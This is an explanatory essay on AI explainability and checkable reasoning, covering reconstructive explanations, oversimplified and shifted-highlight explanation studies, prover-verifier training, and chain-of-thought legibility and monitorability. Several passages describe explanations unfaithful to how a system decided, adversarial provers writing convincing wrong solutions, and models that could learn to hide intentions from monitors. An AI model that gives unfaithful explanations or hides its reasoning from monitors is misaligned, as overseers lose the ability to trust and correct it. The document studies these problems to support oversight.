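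Decision trees are a fairly easy case because most of their guaranteed explanations were already close to seven features. Complex neural networks are much harder. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) reports no observable improvement since 2019 in finding fully guaranteed explanations for them. Researchers have instead looked for explanations that hold only for inputs within some distance of the current one. For example, when all four alarms are on, the robot is guaranteed to halt as long as no more than one alarm changes, so the explanation doesn't need to name any of them. This limits the guarantee, but the robot can state the limit exactly, and the explanation may suit a supervisor who only needs to know about the next half-minute. Marques-Silva also notes that publicly available logic-based explainers can contain bugs, which could make a supposedly guaranteed explanation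 wrong.

The tests by Izza and colleagues show how much shorter an explanation gets for a given loss of certainty. None of them involved people, so they don't show whether anyone understands an explanation about spam better when it has 3.7 features instead of 7.4.

### Telling a different story from the one the system followed

A probabilistic explanation still describes what the system computes. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) deliberately gave up this link between explanation and computation. They argued that a trace of a program's steps suits the engineers who maintain it far better than the people who use it, so their program REX built a separate argument for each conclusion.

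Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning the system followed from the line of explanation the user receives. The explaining component takes some elements of the system's reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them, using knowledge the system may never have used. If the system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the component can substitute one the user understands. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, used this approach to explain plans for shaping parts on a lathe, without relying on a trace of how the planning software had solved the problem.

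Wick's main defence is that human experts do the same. They remember few details of how they solved a problem, so when explaining it, they combine those details with other knowledge, such as textbook material. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. The suggestion has some merit, because the physicians who could not justify the rules they followed would have given useless explanations if they had merely reported those rules. But the comparison also counts against the approach, because an expert's reconstruction can misstate the reasons for a decision without anyone noticing.

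Wick recalls heated discussions at workshops in 1988 and 1990 about whether explanation is a problem-solving task in its own right. At a similar workshop in 1993, most participants accepted that it is, though Wick thought serious questions remained.

Simplifying harms supervision most when the system is right for a bad reason. Suppose the rescue robot has learned to avoid corridors with red doors because those corridors happened to have weak floors in its training buildings. The main corridor has a red door and a weak floor. The explaining component finds the strain reading and reports that the floor may not hold the robot. This is true, brief and a good reason to take another route, so the supervisor approves. In the next building the weak floor is behind a white door, and the robot drives onto it. The explanation was valid but not faithful to how the robot chose its route. A clumsier explanation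 that mentioned the doors would have let the supervisor anticipate the problem.

A reconstruction can also be wrong about the task itself. Baer and colleagues describe three earlier experiments, on identifying birds, classifying architectural styles and solving logic puzzles, that gave people deliberately incorrect explanations. People did worse in all three, and in the architecture experiment the damage lasted after they stopped working with the AI. These results show that an incorrect reconstruction can do harm, but they aren't evidence against sound ones.

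Reconstruction is easier to defend as a check on the system. Wick notes that a conclusion deserves more confidence if several methods support it, and that trying to justify a rule the system has learned may turn up exceptions the learning process missed. If the explaining component can't find a good argument for avoiding the corridor, the robot should tell the supervisor. If it finds one, the robot can label it as an independent argument instead of presenting it as the reason for its choice. This short label removes the deception, but the supervisor still doesn't learn about the doors.

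### Oversimplified reasons for choosing a song

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested simplified explanations on people. They call an explanation sound to the extent that each part of it describes the system truthfully, and complete to the extent that it describes the whole system. (This is a different idea from a complete explanation in model reconciliation, which only has to make the plan look best.)

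The system recommended music by finding artists through listeners with similar tastes, then choosing songs using 100 decision trees, each of which predicted whether the participant would like a song. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and said after each one why they thought the system had chosen it. Each person had one of four versions of the explanations on paper.

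| Version | Reasons for the song | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, a chart of the whole process |
| Medium on both | One tree trained to imitate the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's confidence |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Simplified but complete | An imitation tree that used a single feature, such as loudness | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, a chart of the whole process |

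People given the fullest version had three of the four highest scores for understanding the system, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected it to overload people and the medium version to do best. The simplified but complete version came second on average, and the other two did worst.

Kulesza and colleagues report that people experienced more mental demand when their explanations were heavily oversimplified (very low in soundness). One participant, whose explanations kept naming loudness, said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". The comment suggests that people who suspect a reason is too simple have to work out what is missing. The three lowest trust ratings also came from this group, who rated their explanations as incomplete as well as inaccurate, although the explanations covered the whole process. A supervisor who notices one oversimplified reason may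 similarly stop believing the accurate parts.

The same group nevertheless gave the most favourable ratings when the researchers subtracted perceived costs from perceived benefits. Costs combined mental demand, effort and frustration from the NASA-TLX questionnaire, and benefits came from questions about whether the time was worth spending. People may have found the explanations demanding but worthwhile. With only four people in the group, one or two unusual answers could also have produced either result.

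Truthful detail had its own drawbacks. People who saw the sample of trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others. They also looked less at the chart, which gave the clearest account of the overall process. A sound explanation of one step can take up so much attention that people miss an easier explanation of the rest.

The scoring somewhat favoured the sound versions. Kulesza and colleagues subtracted wrong statements from right ones, and counted it as wrong to say that the system followed a single path through one tree. People with the medium version saw a single tree, so some of their low scores may show that they understood the explanation and believed it. In that case, the simplification misled them without confusing them. Sessions also lasted up to two hours, so the study can't show that the fullest version would be best for someone with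 half a minute.

### Highlights in slightly the wrong place

The single-feature explanations were both simpler and less correct, so it is hard to tell which property caused which effect. Baer and colleagues isolated the effect of correctness in their experiment with 200 people and jagged lines. The heatmaps all looked alike and differed only in correctness. One group saw fully correct heatmaps, in which the highlight covered the deciding peak or valley. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlight left or right so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the correct stretch.

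The table shows how often people correctly predicted the AI's decision in the 20 test rounds and how many could describe the rule afterwards. Guessing would score 50% on the predictions.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Decisions predicted correctly | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

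The result for the first step down, to the 85% heatmaps, is inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a loss of 10 points, or two more mistakes in 20 rounds, would matter. They could neither detect a loss nor rule out one that large.

Compared with fully correct heatmaps, those that were 70% and 55% correct clearly reduced accuracy, by 14.6 and 16.5 points. Going from 70% to 55% made little further difference, and the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points between these two levels. They took this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. That is plausible, but the estimated losses for the first two steps were similar (6.6 and 8.1 points), so accuracy may instead have fallen steadily until it could hardly fall further.

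With fully correct heatmaps, some participants did very well and others hardly better than chance, a split the averages don't show. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Lower correctness mostly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the explanation at all. During practice, only the group with fully correct heatmaps did reliably better than guessing, and it did so by the seventh round.

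A shifted highlight may do so much damage because it shows more of one side of a peak than the other, so the highlighted part looks like a slope. The researchers shifted highlights in both directions at random, so the slope's direction is unrelated to the class. Many participants did name trends or other irrelevant features as the AI's rule. But the experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the worst heatmaps misled people or were merely useless.

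It also doesn't show how correct other kinds of explanation need to be. "85%" here is the overlap between a highlight and a stretch of line, not the probability that a set of named alarms settles a decision. Earlier studies that Baer and colleagues review found no clear link between measured correctness and how well people performed with images, but people can often recognise what is in a picture whatever the explanation highlights.

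Most people who received a bad explanation could not tell that it was bad. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With heatmaps that were 70% and 55% correct, 40% and 37% still agreed, although those groups' predictions were barely better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), but otherwise the correlation was mostly close to zero. Even in the fully correct group, the correlation came mainly from people who predicted well. Among those who scored below 80%, ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy.

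The music listeners seemed to notice when their explanations were too simple. They knew the songs and could hear more in them than loudness. A supervisor who knows the building may also catch an oversimplified reason, but one who relies on the robot for everything they know about an unfamiliar sensor probably won't.

### When a less exact explanation could pay

These results weaken the case for putting correctness first. A small loss of correctness may go unnoticed and do little harm, and full correctness is not enough to make people understand. Nearly three-quarters of people shown fully correct heatmaps could not describe a rule as simple as "peaks are A and valleys are B". Telling people what to look for might do more good than putting the same effort into raising an explanation's correctness from 85% to 100%.

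The results also give reason for caution about simplifying freely. A moderate loss of correctness removed nearly all the benefit, and people's own ratings showed little sign of this. The less correct heatmaps were no easier to read, so the experiment measured the effect of losing correctness without any gain in simplicity to offset it.

A deadline could provide that gain. Suppose only 25% of supervisors can finish an exact explanation in half a minute, while 91% can finish a simplified one, and anyone who doesn't finish guesses. If those who finish do as well as Baer's participants, supervisors given the exact explanation predict correctly 55% of the time (0.25 × 69.0% + 0.75 × 50%). With a simplified explanation that lowers accuracy only as much as the 85% heatmaps did, they predict correctly 61% of the time. If it lowers accuracy as much as the 70% heatmaps did, the figure is 54%, which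 is no better than with the exact explanation.

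## Training AI systems to give reasoning that people can check

Language models can work through a problem in words before they answer, and the intermediate steps they write are called a chain of thought. Developers can try to train models to write these steps clearly instead of adding an explanation afterwards. The legibility of a chain of thought is how easily a person or a weaker model can check whether it is correct. Training a model to be more accurate can make its reasoning less legible.

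### Right answers in unreadable steps

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used reinforcement learning to train a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

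When training rewards only the final answer, a clear solution and a garbled one receive the same reward if both end in the right number. If solving a problem three times makes the right answer slightly more likely, training strengthens that habit, even if it tires the reader. Training also doesn't correct changes in wording that don't affect the answer. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about chains of thought, gives this explanation for a phrase from OpenAI's o3 model, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that the phrase is an efficient private code, because repeating a word would serve no purpose in such a code.

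To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. The judges saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and had to decide whether the whole solution was correct, not just its final answer. They could reliably judge solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

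The loss was greatest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to check. It might be even greater on harder mathematics. An adult can often solve a grade-school problem in 45 seconds, so some judges who could not follow the solution may have worked out the answer themselves.

### A strong prover and a weak verifier

The remedy that Kirchner and colleagues tested is to make the model write for a weaker reader during training. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. Ideally, the pair would meet two conditions:

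- Completeness: the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every one of its solutions.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

(Completeness here is unrelated to a complete explanation in model reconciliation.) Both conditions are necessary because a verifier could avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything, or avoid being fooled by rejecting everything. Real networks meet neither condition perfectly, so the researchers looked for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that is hard to fool.

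A verifier can only become hard to fool by practising on convincing mistakes. The researchers therefore gave the prover two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the adversarial role it tries to write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. Each round of training has two phases:

1. The verifier, starting from a fresh copy of the small model, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
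2. The prover, also starting afresh, writes a batch of solutions to each problem in one of its roles. Software compares the final answers with the known ones, the verifier scores the solutions, and the prover learns from a reward that combines the two.

The new solutions then go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the next verifier is less likely to accept mistakes that the previous one missed.

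The reward is based on V′, a solution's score minus the average score of its batch. In the helpful role, a correct solution with V′ above zero gets V′, and an incorrect one gets −V′. Any solution at or below the average gets −1. In the adversarial role, the rewards for correct and incorrect solutions swap. The table gives an invented batch for the helpful role, with an average score of 1.

| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward |
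|---|---|---|---|
| First, correct | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Second, incorrect | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Third, correct | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Fourth, incorrect | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The third solution is right, but it gets the same penalty as the two wrong ones because the verifier rates it unconvincing. Training therefore discourages some correct solutions, which is one way it could reduce accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding every correct solution more than any incorrect one, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the prover's two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not it was right, it eventually answered fewer than 20% of problems correctly.

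They proved that this kind of game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness can both hold, provided the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover then gives its best response. The proof assumes provers that can compute any function, so it does not guarantee that training real networks will reach that outcome.

The size of the verifier also matters. The method worked when the verifier's initial training used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced poor solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check the work, while a prover may easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule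 out that the method would have worked in these cases with other training settings.

### The accuracy that training did not recover

By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems. But it had gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%. This 20-point difference is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct.

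Keeping solutions readable may reduce accuracy less than these results suggest. A developer could train for correctness alone and stop while the solutions were still readable, which might give a better combination of accuracy and legibility than training until they became garbled. Kirchner and colleagues mention this option but know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

In one of OpenAI's examples, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The starting model gives two short lines, one for Shawna's age (9) and one for her father's (45). After five rounds, the prover identifies whose age it will calculate at each step and repeats the relevant fact from the problem. This solution is longer, but a reader can check each line against one sentence of the question without remembering the others.

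The evidence is weaker on whether people can catch mistakes that a model has made convincing. In the main experiment, the incorrect solutions were the helpful prover's ordinary errors. Only a pilot study with ten judges used solutions from the adversarial role. Those judges caught fewer of the mistakes from later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. Kirchner and colleagues take the trend as a sign that what is hard for a small model to check is also hard for people. But the verifier had trained on such mistakes and the judges had not, so human supervisors may still be fooled by mistakes that the verifier has learned to catch.

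The method also needs problems with known answers. Developers of a rescue robot could get those from simulated buildings, where software can calculate the best route, but they would have to hope that the robot's explanations stayed clear in real buildings. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single set of mathematics problems and did not test whether the clarity carried over to anything else.

### One model to solve and another to rewrite

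Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could turn an illegible solution into a legible one, and Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, takes the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. An adversarial version of the translator again produces convincing mistakes for the verifier to train on.

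Splitting the work between a solver and a translator requires a different definition of completeness. The verifier must accept the rewritten solution whenever its answer is correct, but the answer doesn't always have to be correct, because the solver's mistakes don't count against the translator. Kim and Lee call the translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's.

The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the verifier's scores are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version gets −2 if it changes the solver's answer or scores at or below the average. Any other version gets its rescaled score if the solver was right, and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong.

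| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. But that is nearly guaranteed once a translator learns to copy the final answer. It is harder to show that the rewritten solutions are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They observed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and that the adversarial translator took longer to fool the second verifier than the first.

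22.3% is probably an overestimate of the accuracy loss that the translator prevents. Ordinary training reduced accuracy by a quarter in Kirchner's version, but by about 60% in Kim and Lee's. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may account for part of the loss. They also used small, fairly old models.

A supervisor should worry more about the 43% of problems that the solver got wrong, because the translator has to keep those answers and so must argue for false conclusions. Kim and Lee try to discourage convincing arguments for wrong answers by subtracting the verifier's rescaled score, but they also give unconvincing versions a flat penalty of −2. With four versions, a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing argument for a wrong answer gets about −1.7 at worst. The training therefore still favours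 making wrong answers look better than average. Dropping the flat penalty when the solver is wrong would remove that incentive.

The rewritten solution can also differ from the solver's reasoning, because only the final answers have to match. If the solver reached 45 by a lucky guess, the translator could supply a textbook derivation, just as a reconstructive explanation can give a sound argument that the system never used. Requiring the translator to keep the solver's intermediate results would make such substitutions harder, though it might also preserve unnecessary steps.

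### Checking a solution and learning how the model reached it

For some purposes, an explanation can depart from the model's actual reasoning without doing harm. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution regardless of how the model found it, from explaining the model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is right. A mathematician who wants to know if a theorem is true needs only a valid proof, but a supervisor deciding whether to rely on a model again also needs a faithful account of its reasoning. This is because a model that has memorised the answer to a test question may write a flawless derivation and then fail when someone changes the numbers.

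Even in the original chain of thought, a reader may be able to follow every sentence and still not know which ones led to the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured a reasoning step's importance by how much including it changed the model's expected score, which they estimated by having the model finish the problem many times. If the model would finish correctly 50% of the time before a step and 80% of the time after it, the step is worth 30 percentage points. Other language models then judged each step's importance from the text alone. The more capable judges did only slightly better than a simple baseline.

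Developers can directly train models to give reasoning that people can check. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the text reduces uncertainty about what the model will do. If a model approves half of all requests, reasoning that always reveals the decision in advance carries one bit of information, and reasoning that fits either decision equally well carries none. The extra training improved all three models tested whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because earlier training had compressed it. In models that had not been degraded, it helped monitoring software predict unsafe responses.

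Mutual information alone does not make reasoning readable, since reasoning in a private code could predict the output perfectly. But this approach avoids training a model to satisfy the monitor that is supposed to catch it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own method, pressure on the chain of thought could teach a model to hide its intentions. This is another reason to use a separate translator, which leaves the original text unchanged for inspection.

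### How legible reasoning models are now

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a clear answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Legibility was worse on harder questions and in larger models trained the same way. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible lowered accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the models were using the illegible text.

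The most striking of these results did not hold up when another researcher repeated the test. Anyone can download R1, so several companies run copies of it, and the study had used only one of these companies for its main R1 test. The repeat used a different company, with the same 100 science questions, three answers to each, and the same language model scoring legibility, where higher scores mean less legible reasoning.

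| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Answers scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Fully correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The second host's copy was more accurate as well as more legible, so the first host had probably set the model up badly. Jose has accepted that the new test is convincing and that the paper's evidence does not support some of its conclusions. The experiment on cutting reasoning short may still show that models benefit from text that people can't read. It does not show that this text helps them more than legible reasoning would, because removing a poor argument can do harm if nothing replaces it.

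Legibility is also hard to score. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, published in April 2026, describes the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limitations of using a language model to detect it. Such a model may give a low score to a Chinese passage that is clear to anyone who reads Chinese.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) give a weak model part of a stronger model's reasoning and test whether it can finish the problem, instead of asking a judge for an opinion. They call the benefit to the weak model transfer utility and measure it on 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models, covering competition mathematics, law-school admission questions and graduate-level science. The ranking of the 12 models was much the same across different weak models.

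GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy (81%) but ranked near the bottom for transfer utility, while QwQ, with 51% accuracy, ranked near the top. Across the 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was only −0.35, which is weak evidence for a legibility tax. Transfer utility correlated more strongly with the length of the reasoning (0.68). DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2 were highly accurate and wrote some of the longest reasoning, and a weak model could check their mathematics well. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning may therefore be hard to follow more because of its compressed style than because of its ability.

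Long reasoning that helps a small model may not help a person who has only half a minute to read it. Roytburg and colleagues did not test people, and a weak model can read thousands of words without getting tired or running out of time.

In another test, weak models judged whether complete chains of thought were correct. Some contained a model's own mistakes, and others contained a wrong answer inserted by a larger model. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that were flagged. The table shows how closely each correlated with transfer utility for one of the weak models.

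| Task | Precision, inserted errors | Recall, inserted errors | Precision, own errors | Recall, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Law-school questions | 0.82 | −0.32 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Science | 0.77 | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.69 |

In mathematics, more legible reasoning was associated with fewer false alarms and more errors caught. With the law-school questions, it was associated with fewer false alarms but not with catching more of the inserted errors, and catching errors matters more to a supervisor. In science, the one encouraging result disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length. They think this is because checking a scientific claim requires facts that a small model doesn't have. A reader can check a multiplication by redoing it, but clear writing doesn't help them check a melting point they don't know.

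Current training does little to encourage legibility. Roytburg and colleagues examined three reward models, which score a language model's output during training. On problems that all 12 language models had solved, the scores barely correlated with transfer utility.

Reports on the newest models suggest that their reasoning is getting harder to read. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. The other is controlling what appears in the chain of thought, which reinforcement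 learning and training on model-generated text can increase. Neither ability is a direct measure of how well a model can be monitored, but OpenAI concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

Outsiders have trouble checking these trends. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural their models' reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much reading the reasoning helps the monitors. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four.

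### When checking is worth the effort

Kirchner's judges were paid to check every solution. A supervisor can approve an answer without checking it, and reasoning that is hard to follow makes that more tempting. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain from checking.

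Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and each uncaught error loses 100 points. Approving everything loses 10 points per decision on average. Redoing the task catches every error but takes 15 points of effort, so the supervisor does better to approve. If a clear explanation lets the supervisor catch 80% of the errors for 4 points of effort, the average loss falls to 6 points (4 from effort and 2 from missed errors), and checking is worthwhile. If an explanation with the same information is harder to follow and takes 9 points of effort to check, the loss is 11 points, so the supervisor does better to approve without reading it and catches no errors.

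Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check. When the maze was easy, explanations made little difference, since people could check the answer almost as quickly without one. Explanations that were harder to check were less useful, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

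This helps explain why so many earlier experiments found that explanations did not stop people from accepting bad advice. After reviewing such experiments in *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue that an explanation helps people do better than the AI alone only if it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations don't.

A maze solution is unusually easy to check, because anyone can follow the marked path and see whether it crosses a wall. The rescue supervisor can likewise use the robot's camera to check a claim that a floor is sagging, but cannot check a sensor's strain reading by looking. When the supervisor has no independent way to check a claim, better writing can make it quicker to read but not easier to verify.

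### Proofs that software checks

In mathematics, software can now do most of the checking. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. It comes much closer to soundness than a trained verifier because persuasive wording has no effect on it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

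Checkable reasoning matters more as AI systems solve problems that few people can follow. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) discusses that result alongside a continuing scientific dispute over what such models do when they "reason". In September, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had spent 88 hours finding a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Because a computer has checked the proof, mathematicians can rely on the result without settling that dispute or reading what the agents wrote.

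The same month, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians have valued hard problems partly because people usually had to develop new ideas to solve them, which others could then use elsewhere. If nobody understands a proof, mathematicians get the answer but can't use the ideas behind it in other work.

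A supervisor often cares less about understanding for its own sake and might accept a software-checked proof that the loading bay is the safest route. But the software would check only that this conclusion follows from the robot's map and sensor readings. If the supervisor has just heard over the radio that the loading bay is on fire, the route is wrong even though the proof is still valid. To see that, the supervisor has to know that the proof assumed the loading bay was clear.
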